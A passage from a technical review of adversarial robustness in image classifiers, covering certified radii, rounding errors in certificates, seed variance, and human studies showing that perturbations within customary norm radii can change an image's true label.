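|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SORA* | CIFAR-10 | 48.6% under attack | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8 |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* | CIFAR-10 | 75.7% certified | ℓ1 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Hu and colleagues, on BRONet | ImageNet | 37.6% certified | ℓ2 36/255 | 0.09 |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 49% certified | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.33 |

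If spread evenly across an image, the certified radii in the table amount to less than one level per value, a change too small for an 8-bit image to store. Any permitted change to an 8-bit image must therefore leave most values unchanged. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, for example, an attacker can change at most 36², or 1,296, of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph by one level each.

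People overlook changes much larger than the certified radii. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible and changes from 16/255 as noticeable. It bases this on example images of greyscale ballots, so the thresholds may differ for colour photographs. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Tramèr and colleagues describe random noise of ℓ2 length 19 as imperceptible in a photograph of a goldfinch. The customary ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is thus close to what people overlook, at least on ballots, while the certified radii cover only a small part of that range. Extending the certificates to an ℓ2 radius of 19 would not be safe, because a ball of that size also contains structured changes, and the goldfinch example shows only random noise.

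### Certificates made wrong by rounding

A certificate is still true if its radius is too small, but rounding can make the radius too large, which can make the certificate false. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the exact distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the radius it computes may exceed this distance and include inputs that the classifier labels differently from x.

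Jin and colleagues found such inputs for more than 50% of the cases they tried with random linear classifiers, and for up to 23% with a linear classifier trained on MNIST. They also measured the size of the change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can understate it. When they used a guaranteed upper bound instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix. The errors in the experiments ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the number of features and operations, and some attacks still worked with a margin of 0.1. Choosing a different ε does not help either, because the errors come from the arithmetic.

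The problem persists in newer verification software. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark aimed at floating-point errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. It also cites the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, whose organisers found that running the same verification on different hardware can give different results.

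### Training seeds, attacks and test radii

Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They stopped training each network once it passed 99.4% accuracy. They then gave α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, five minutes per image to prove robustness on 100 test images.

| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
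|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

On a second dataset, where the task is to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the 8 points for LipNeXt. The largest was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

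The comparison is a reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it does not show that the improvements are due to chance. Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss rather than for robustness, and they call the work preliminary. Their radii also fall where the curve is steepest. The mean drops by about 30 points for each 0.001 of radius, so a seed that shifts a network's curve along the radius axis by a quarter of a brightness level is enough to produce a spread this large. Part of the spread may also reflect how hard the proofs are, since an image without a proof after five minutes may still be safe.

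Choosing the best seed works only if its advantage carries over to new images. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared how many were certified in each half. The correlation across seeds was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images.

The test radius can also affect how two training methods compare. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents an alternative to multi-step adversarial training that needs less computation, and tests both on MNIST. The two were about equal at small radii, but multi-step training was ahead by 35 percentage points at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, though all the networks had more than 99.4% accuracy on clean images.

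The best recent evidence on encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation for other tasks, concerns the strength of the attack at a fixed radius. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of 42 frozen pretrained encoders to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the correctly classified images within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. With ViT-B/16, 60.1% of these images were still classified correctly after 10 PGD steps, but only 8.4% were after 200. With DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by just 2 points. Across all 42 encoders, the share still classified correctly after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the drop between 10 and 200 steps.

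Drift predicted the later loss better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Drift is the additional harm that a 10-step attack does beyond a one-step attack, scaled by the harm that a linear approximation predicts. Four encoders trained for robustness lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, so the warning applies mainly to ordinary encoders. The warning also means that an apparent failure beyond a certain radius, or success within it, may partly reflect how long the attack ran.

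Huang and colleagues varied the radius from 0.10 to 0.40 in a smaller check. Encoders with more drift at one radius tended to lose more of their surviving images at the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.615 over ten pairs of radii. This relationship did not hold between 0.30 and 0.40, because most encoders had already failed at 0.40 and differed little from one another. Because some encoders lose more images than others as the radius grows, their ranking could change, but the correlation alone does not show that it did.

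## What happens when the radius is too large, and why does test accuracy hide it?

A model that is correct and robust at x with a radius above ε*(x) must mislabel some input within that radius. This follows from the definitions. To find out whether the customary radii are too large for real images, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by no more than those radii, asked people what digits they saw, and compared the answers with the outputs of robust models. The study extends *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper by the same five researchers.

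### Changing a digit within the radius

The attack takes a test image, say an 8, and looks for the most similar image of a different digit. Two images in the dataset rarely line up well, so Tramèr and colleagues made many variants of each training image by rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing it. They assumed that these variants keep their labels, and checked this assumption with the human study.

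For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the attack picks the variant that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3. Many of those differences are irrelevant to making it a 3, so the attack keeps only the pixels that change by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. Three clusters give eight candidate images. A generative network trained on digits then scores how plausible each candidate is as an example of the new digit. This selection halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784.

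The ℓ∞ attack is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The target is a digit that is easy to reach, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and every pixel moves towards it by up to 0.3 or 0.4. At 0.4, a stroke that the target lacks fades from 1 to 0.6 and a new stroke rises from 0 to 0.4, so they differ by only 0.2. At 0.3 they differ by 0.4, and the old digit stays easier to see.

None of these steps uses the models under test. The algorithm altered 100 random test images in each way, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

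| Permitted change | Success rate, algorithm | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Ambiguity in the original digits cannot explain these results, because all the judges gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The handmade images are the better guide to ε*(x), because the algorithm can fail to find a label-changing alteration that exists. They show that ε*(x) is 0.4 or less for most of the digits tried. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that it may be hard to set a consistent radius for the whole dataset.

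The 2020 paper's count for the ℓ0 attack contains a small error. It reports that people agreed on a new label for 55 images, agreed on the old label for 34, and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. The workshop paper gives 48 instead of 55, which makes the total 100. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, the workshop paper's text gives 14 successes, but its table gives 21%. The higher numbers probably count every image for which a new label was merely the most common answer. Both papers used that looser rule to choose images for testing the models. Under the 70% rule, the success rates would then be 48% and 14%. The correction makes the automated attacks look weaker, but it gives no reason to doubt the 88% for handmade images.

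### Robust models agree with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues tested six models, each with 99% accuracy on unaltered digits, on the algorithm's successful images. The table gives the share of these images to which each model assigned the new, human label. An asterisk marks a kind or size of change that the defence was not designed to resist.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
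| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD-trained, ℓ2 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

ABS and Binary-ABS compare an image with learned models of each digit, and ℓ0-Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. All five robust models agreed with people less often than the undefended network. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.4, but agreed with people on only 8% of the images whose label had changed within that radius. The undefended network also did poorly, so ordinary training doesn't solve the problem.

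The models agreed with people less often on the 0.3 images than on the 0.4 images, although 0.3 is the smaller change. If both changes are large enough to make people label the image differently, the smaller one is less likely to alter a model's output.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The column for 0.3 includes only about 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% corresponds to 7 images. In the workshop paper, the undefended baseline scored 54% on the ℓ0 images and 0% on the ℓ∞ images, no better than several of the robust models. The advantage of being undefended therefore depends on which network is used.

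A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network with PGD at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the label-changing images fell as the radius grew. Networks trained at ℓ1 radii from 0 to 15 showed the same trend on the ℓ0 images.

Even training at radii below 0.1 reduced agreement relative to the undefended network, and training at 0.2 made a network more likely to miss label changes of 0.3 and above. Yet the network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3. Both can be true because PGD searches for any direction that changes this particular network's output, while the label-changing images move towards another digit regardless of the network. Training at 0.2 can stop the network from responding to a faint new stroke and still leave it vulnerable to an optimised pattern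 of the same size. A radius below ε*(x) thus removes the failure that the theory guarantees, but it can still make a model less responsive to real changes beyond the radius.

### A valid certificate for the wrong label

The certified model in the study was trained with CROWN-IBP, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. CROWN-IBP builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, its value lies between 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score. If all these bounds are positive, no change within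 the radius can alter the model's prediction.

These intervals are loose because they don't account for neurons depending on the same pixels. CROWN, an earlier verification method, gets tighter bounds by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines and tracing the result back from the output to the pixels. CROWN-IBP uses these tighter bounds early in training and, in the MNIST experiments, gradually shifts to plain intervals.

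At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the best network that Zhang and colleagues trained had an ordinary error of 2.17% and a verified error (one minus certified accuracy) of 12.06%. It misclassified 9.47% of the images under a 200-step PGD attack, so its robust error lies between 9.47% and 12.06%. By the usual measure, the network's robustness was high.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a pretrained network from this work, with a certified accuracy of 87%, on the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within a radius of 0.4. Its output matched the original labels on 96% of them but the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It matched the human labels on 12% of the 50 handmade images.

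People kept the original label for 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, and a program that always returned the original label would do as well as the network. The network therefore gained nothing from seeing the alterations. Its errors on the handmade images are not random, even though 12% is close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. If those 50 images were certified as often as the whole test set (87%), at least 88% + 87% − 100% = 75% of them had both a new label from people and a proof that the network would return the old one.

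The proof was correct, but certified accuracy also assumes that the true label stays constant, and for most of the handmade images it changed.

The smaller radius has the same problem to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues reached a verified error of 7.02% at 0.3, where 26% of the handmade alterations changed the label. If both figures apply to the same population of digits, at least 19% of digits have a certificate that covers an image with a different correct label. Researchers still use this benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that several methods converge to similar results on MNIST at 0.3, and suggests that they have probably reached a performance barrier caused by the limits of interval-based training. But even if a method overcame that barrier, part of its improvement would come from certifying digits whose labels change within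 the radius.

### Why the test set does not reveal the problem

Ordinary accuracy uses unaltered images, so it cannot show whether a model notices when a perturbation changes an image's correct label. Robust accuracy at too large a radius includes such images but scores them against the old label, so it counts the model as correct when it misses the change. To do well on both measures, a model still has to fit the training data, recognise new digits and be robust at that radius.

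A model can still fit the data because MNIST has few images near the places where labels change. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports a distance of about 0.737 between a training image and the nearest one with a different label. ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3 around two such images therefore do not touch, and balls of radius 0.4 overlap only slightly. But people saw a different digit after changes of 0.4 or less. The altered digits have grey strokes of uneven brightness, while MNIST images are centred, straightened and almost black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset collected in the same way might not contain such digits.

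Jacobsen and colleagues built an artificial example of the same blind spot. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which. A classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates gets nearly 100% of test points right, because a random point has only about 2% of its squared length in those 10. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ignored coordinates until the total length is 1.3. This takes an ℓ2 change of about 0.70 for a typical point. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier's output cannot have changed. A random test set would practically never include such a point.

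To recognise new digits, the model also needs features that predict the label and stay the same under large changes. One candidate is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST. In a black-and-white image, changing pixels by 0.4 does not affect this count. The workshop paper goes further and describes a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. A 1 with added strokes just below 0.5 looks like a 4 to a person, but rounding removes the strokes and restores the original 1.

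### The overly robust features model

Tramèr and colleagues describe this situation with a task in which the oracle uses one feature and a robust classifier can succeed with another. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k

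The oracle's label is the sign of x₁. In the real world k might be 100, so x₂ matches the oracle's label only 50.5% of the time. Datasets leave out unusual inputs, and the model represents this by reducing k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the oracle's label in (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%, of cases. A share δ of the labels in the dataset is also wrong.

Consider two classifiers, one that reads the sign of x₁ and another that reads the sign of x₂. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, a change just above 0.5 reverses its sign and therefore the true label. Since x₂ is 1 or −1, a change of 0.99 leaves its sign alone. Without label noise, the classifiers perform as follows:

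| | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.6 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Worst-case agreement with the oracle at 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

Training for robustness at a radius of 0.4 favours x₁, the feature that determines the label. At 0.6 it favours x₂, and the only visible sign is a 4.5-point drop in ordinary accuracy. At this radius, ranking the classifiers by robust accuracy gives the opposite order to ranking them by agreement with the oracle.

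Lemma 7 in the paper states the general result for x₂, which is that the classifier sign(x₂) has an accuracy above 1 − α/2 on the dataset even under changes of 0.99, while its agreement with the oracle under such changes is 0%. The 0% agreement is easy to prove. If x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, the attacker moves x₁ by slightly more than 0.5, which changes the oracle's label but not the classifier's, so the two disagree. If x₁ and x₂ have different signs, the oracle and the classifier already disagree, so the attacker does nothing.

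The accuracy bound needs a correction for label noise. Let p = (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2 be the probability that x₂ matches the oracle. The classifier matches the dataset's label if x₂ and the label are both right or both wrong, so its accuracy is

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = 1 − (α/2 + δ)/(1 + α).

The accuracy is at least 1 − α/2 only if the label noise δ is at most α²/2. With α = 0.1, that limit is 0.5%. At 1% noise the accuracy is about 94.5%, just below the claimed 95%. The paper's proof leaves out δ, but the omission makes little difference when the noise is small and doesn't affect the disagreement with the oracle.

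Lemma 6 concerns ordinary training and has a more serious gap. According to the lemma, the most accurate classifier on the dataset agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but an ℓ∞ change proportional to 1/√d reduces the agreement to 0%. The proof treats this classifier as a weighted sum of all the features, with weights of order 1/√d on x₃ to x_{d+2}. An attacker who moves each of these d features by c/√d can then shift the sum by an amount proportional to c, which reverses the answer if c is large enough.

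The first half of the lemma is true, but it does not imply the vulnerability, because the most accurate classifier does not need those features. The dataset's label depends only on x₁ and on noise unrelated to the other features, so they add no information once x₁ is known. The sign of x₁ is the best prediction, and no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse it.

A footnote in the paper suggests an alternative that repairs most of the claim, which is to make x₁ hard to learn. Suppose that the classifier cannot use x₁ at all, and let S be the sum of x₃ to x_{d+2} divided by √d. S has mean z and variance 1.1, and x₂ is right 21 times as often as it is wrong, so the best classifier takes the sign of

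(2/1.1) · S + ln(21) · x₂ ≈ 1.82S + 3.04x₂.

It agrees with the oracle on about 96% of inputs. For a typical input with z = 1, S and x₂ are both 1 and the total is 4.86. Lowering each of the d normal features by ε lowers S by ε√d, so its answer changes once ε exceeds about 2.67/√d. With 10,000 such features, that threshold is 0.027, and a change of 0.06 reverses more than 99.9% of its correct answers. Reversing the oracle's label requires a change more than eight times as large.

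The model shows only that excessive invariance can coexist with high test accuracy. The evidence that MNIST has overly robust features comes from the certified network. It classifies new digits with about 98% accuracy, yet its predictions provably stay the same under changes that people notice.

### Training against both failures

In the worked model, someone who knows that x₂ to x_{d+2} are irrelevant can randomise them during training, which leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. This is data augmentation, which means adding altered training examples that keep their labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested it by training MNIST networks against rotations, shifts and ℓ∞ changes together. For each training image, they sampled ten rotations and shifts, ran 40 PGD steps from each, and trained on the most harmful result.

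Augmentation places more digits in the gaps between classes, so a radius that is too large starts to produce conflicting labels. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the radius started at 0.2 and increased in steps of 0.05. Networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often than those trained without it, but at large radii they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

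A more direct approach is to train on label-changing images with their new labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated 500 such images with the algorithm from the 2020 study and asked ten people to label them. The researchers used the architecture of Mądry and colleagues and PGD at 0.3, and tested on 100 of the handmade images.

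| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Handmade label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the original finding with newly trained networks, though not with new test images. Adversarial training lowered agreement with people by 22 points. Training on label-changing images afterwards recovered 9 of those points but lowered robustness to PGD by 37. Training on both kinds of image together gave a better balance. Robustness to PGD was 10 points lower than with adversarial training alone, and agreement with people was 13 points higher.

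Whether that balance is worth having depends on the mix of attacks a model will face. Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training gives the highest overall accuracy if label-changing images make up 43% to 90% of the attacks. Adversarial training alone does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it.

When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network further with new labels assigned by the algorithm instead of by humans, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. Using this method on a larger scale would therefore require many human judgements. The results also come from one small architecture, and with 100 test images, each score in the last column is uncertain by roughly 8 to 10 points either way. Joint training was also unstable. At one point it reached 87% against PGD and 76% on the handmade images, but choosing that point from the test results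 overstates the method's performance.

### Does the effect depend on MNIST?

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and Jacobsen and colleagues themselves call it a poor choice for most research on adversarial examples. Its pixels are nearly black or white, so a radius of 0.4 is achievable. A network trained on photographs could not ignore changes that large and still recognise much.

Both papers reply that MNIST was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. If norm balls are a good definition of robustness for any vision task, they should be for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same tradeoff on other tasks once models become robust enough. This argument is a good answer to the claim that robustness on MNIST was nearly solved, but it does not establish how large the effect is elsewhere, since the ease of robust training and the distance between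 classes differ from task to task.

Graphs provide better evidence that the effect is not limited to digits. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and links, under attacks that add or remove links. The researchers know how the links arise in artificial graphs, so they can calculate a node's most probable class before and after an attack. This calculation replaces the human judges and can cover thousands of cases.

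In these graphs, a link is 4.2 times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes (0.63% against 0.15%). Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 4.2. Suppose a node's features give no information about its class and it has two neighbours, both from class A. If an attacker adds three links to nodes in class B, the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of B. A model that is robust to three added links still has to predict A.

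Perturbations within the usual limits often change a node's most probable class. In one setting, where features alone allow 68.4% accuracy, adding three links changed the most probable class of 46.8% of the nodes. Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of each model's robustness lay beyond the point where the most probable class changes. With less informative features, this share was 30.3% for a standard graph convolutional network under a weak attack and 11.4% under a strong one. Every graph neural network they tested had some robustness beyond that point, even without adversarial training.

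They also found a partial remedy in label propagation, which spreads the known labels of nodes along the links. Combining it with the network's predictions reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. This makes sense because the network alone uses only features and links, while the neighbours' labels show directly which class the new links favour.

The oracle is more open to question for graphs than for digits, because altering an image changes the thing that people label, while adding links may change only the evidence about a node. A fraudster who links to many honest users is still a fraudster, so a detector should not change its prediction. If someone takes over an honest account and uses it to contact other fraudsters, the detector should change its prediction. The most probable class changes in both cases, so the calculation treats them alike. Gosch and colleagues had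 no such calculation for real graphs. In the citation network Cora-ML, the typical prediction for a node with one link stayed the same after more than ten changes, which they take as a likely sign of the same effect.

For photographs the evidence is less direct. Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, used eye-tracking data from 25 people to decide which parts of an image to cover or replace. They concluded that label-changing examples are possible on complex datasets but take careful work to construct. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them. The customary radius for colour images, 8/255, may already be too large in some cases. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against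 Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack within that radius that led most people, choosing from a short list of classes, to call a picture of a house a road.

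## At what radius do natural images change meaning?

Tramèr and colleagues changed an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise made no visible difference, while the other change replaced the bird with a pineapple. A classifier that labels the goldfinch correctly and is robust at an ℓ2 radius of 19 around it must also label the pineapple image a goldfinch. In a second example, a change of length 22 replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry.

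The ℓ2 norm allows this because an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a small area. If replacing an object changes each colour value it covers by about 0.3, a perturbation of length 19 can change 19²/0.3², or about 4,000, values. At three values per pixel, that is about 1,340 pixels, or a square 37 pixels wide, which covers less than 3% of a 224 × 224 photograph. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset that contains small objects. At an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, where Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images, the same calculation gives only about 33 pixels, so the pineapple example is not evidence against the certificates in use.

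### Evidence between 16/255 and 32/255

Nobody can paste in a pineapple under a small ℓ∞ limit, because no colour value may move far. The attacker has to redraw the picture faintly, all over. Tramèr and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which changes of this kind affected what an image appeared to show:

- At 16/255, Co and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the look of a shower curtain print. Shower curtains are an ImageNet class too. Random noise of the same size has no such effect.
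- At 25/255, Sharif and colleagues (2018) could reliably mislead people who were labelling CIFAR-10 images.
- At 32/255, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) moved CIFAR-10 images gradually from one class towards another.

The result at 25/255 is the most direct evidence because it concerns human labels. The cat example is weaker, since most people may still see a cat beneath the pattern. All three radii are at least twice the customary 8/255, but some researchers have trained models at radii that large. Tramèr and colleagues name two groups that tried to make CIFAR-10 models robust at 32/255, and suspect that the resulting models are already too invariant.

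Tsipras and colleagues found their changes by attacking a network trained to be robust to very small perturbations. Against an ordinary network, the most damaging change usually looks like noise to people. A robust network is insensitive to much of that noise, so an attacker has to alter shapes and textures that people also use to recognize images. Later studies with human subjects use the same method.

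### People labelling images attacked at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the best count of images that change meaning at the customary radius, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time, and kept the 2,629 test images that it got wrong under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled every attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three researchers then labelled the originals.

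On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Human accuracy was 25% lower than on the original images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, whose original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, or roughly 280, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The researchers call these deceptive. The others are ambiguous and show no clear object.

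Only the deceptive images are evidence about the class-change distance ε*(x), because its definition excludes changes that leave an image impossible to label. They make up about 2.8% of the 10,000 test images, and for most of them ε*(x) is probably 8/255 or less. The true share could well be higher, because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool a network, not changes that convince people. It could also be lower, because the panel was only three colleagues and some of the originals were hard to label even before the attack.

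On the deceptive images, the network changes its answer along with the people, whereas robust models kept the old label on the altered MNIST digits when people saw a new one. Robust accuracy counts the network's change as an error. So the study is evidence that 8/255 is too large for some images, but not that the network is excessively invariant. Any invariance-based adversarial examples would be among the 7,371 attacked images for which the network kept the original label, and nobody labelled those.

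Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have labelled all 7,371 correctly, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the attacked test set. The attack accounts for only part of the remaining 9.5 points, about 6.6 if the 25% drop is in percentage points. The rest are mistakes that people also made on the original images.

The same paper fits curves to hundreds of training runs and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 100 million times the computation in all their experiments.

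One proposal is to drop invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. However, the list of invalid images depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack alters the images differently for each network.

### Steering people towards a chosen category

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a larger study with bigger photographs. They recruited 119 people online, showed them animal pictures of 224 × 224 pixels for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They had altered the pictures by running PGD on versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, keeping each change within a fixed ℓ2 length. They also measured how often each person answered at random and corrected for it.

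At an ℓ2 length of 30, changes computed from an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on how people categorized images. When changes of the same length were computed from a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues chose the new category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. On photographs from the internet and social media, they picked it 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people's answers differed from the original category.

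The 60% figure is better evidence of a change in meaning than the 90% figure. Viewers could not answer "none of these", so the 90% includes pictures that had merely become unreadable. But the 60% is an average over people and images, so it does not give the share of photographs with ε*(x) below 30.

A length of 30 is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, more than the customary radius allows. Weaker effects begin at shorter lengths. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that the chance that people choose the intended category passes 10% at a length of about 9, equivalent to 6 levels per value. The estimate is rough, since the scores they give for two weaker methods fall outside the range they say they searched. An ℓ2 limit also allows larger changes in some places than in others, so a perturbation of length 9 need not fit within 8/255. They tried ℓ∞ limits too and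 judged the effects comparable, but only from their own inspection of the images.

Both studies can only overestimate how far an image is from a change of meaning. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a separately trained copy of the robust network. A network that matched human vision more closely might find smaller perturbations that change people's answers.

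### What the distance between classes measures

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Yang and colleagues that image classes are well separated. For every training image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table lists the smallest such distance in each dataset, converted to brightness levels out of 255. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

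| Dataset | Radius Yang and colleagues compare with | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

The figures leave out a few faulty images. SVHN, for instance, contains one image that appears twice with different labels and another that is mostly noise. Distances from test images to the nearest training image of another class were slightly larger in all four datasets.

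Half the smallest distance between images with different labels is the largest radius at which no two balls with different labels overlap. At 8/255, no such balls overlap in any of the datasets. At 16/255, the balls around the closest pair in SVHN overlap, so a model would have to give the points they share two different labels. The same would be true of the closest pair in CIFAR-10 at 32/255.

But passing this test does not make a radius safe. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image in the dataset with a different label. If that label is right, the difference between the two images is one of the changes over which the definition of ε*(x) takes the minimum. Therefore

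ε*(x) ≤ D(x).

Distances between images in a dataset don't give a lower bound on the radius at which an image changes meaning, because the nearest image that people would put in another class may not be in the dataset. In CIFAR-10, D(x), the distance from x to the nearest image with a different label, is at least 54/255 for every training image, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive versions of test images within 8/255 of the originals.

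The gap is so large because photographs of different classes also differ in background, lighting and position, which all add to the distance. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical ℓ2 distance between ImageNet images at about 130, more than four times the size of the perturbations that led people to pick a chosen category 60% of the time. They also tried moving each image straight towards a real photograph from the intended category. Moving it by up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance, had no effect on people's answers.

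Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the whole distribution. They claim that close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should both be possible. This is compatible with the human studies because those studies used altered images that no test set contains.

Later measurements have the same limit. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes are typically separated under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, including when distance is measured between network representations. A distance above zero rules out identical images with different labels, but it does not show which radius would be safe. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also measures distances within each class, since even in well-separated data an image can be closer to a member of another class than to members of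 its own.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

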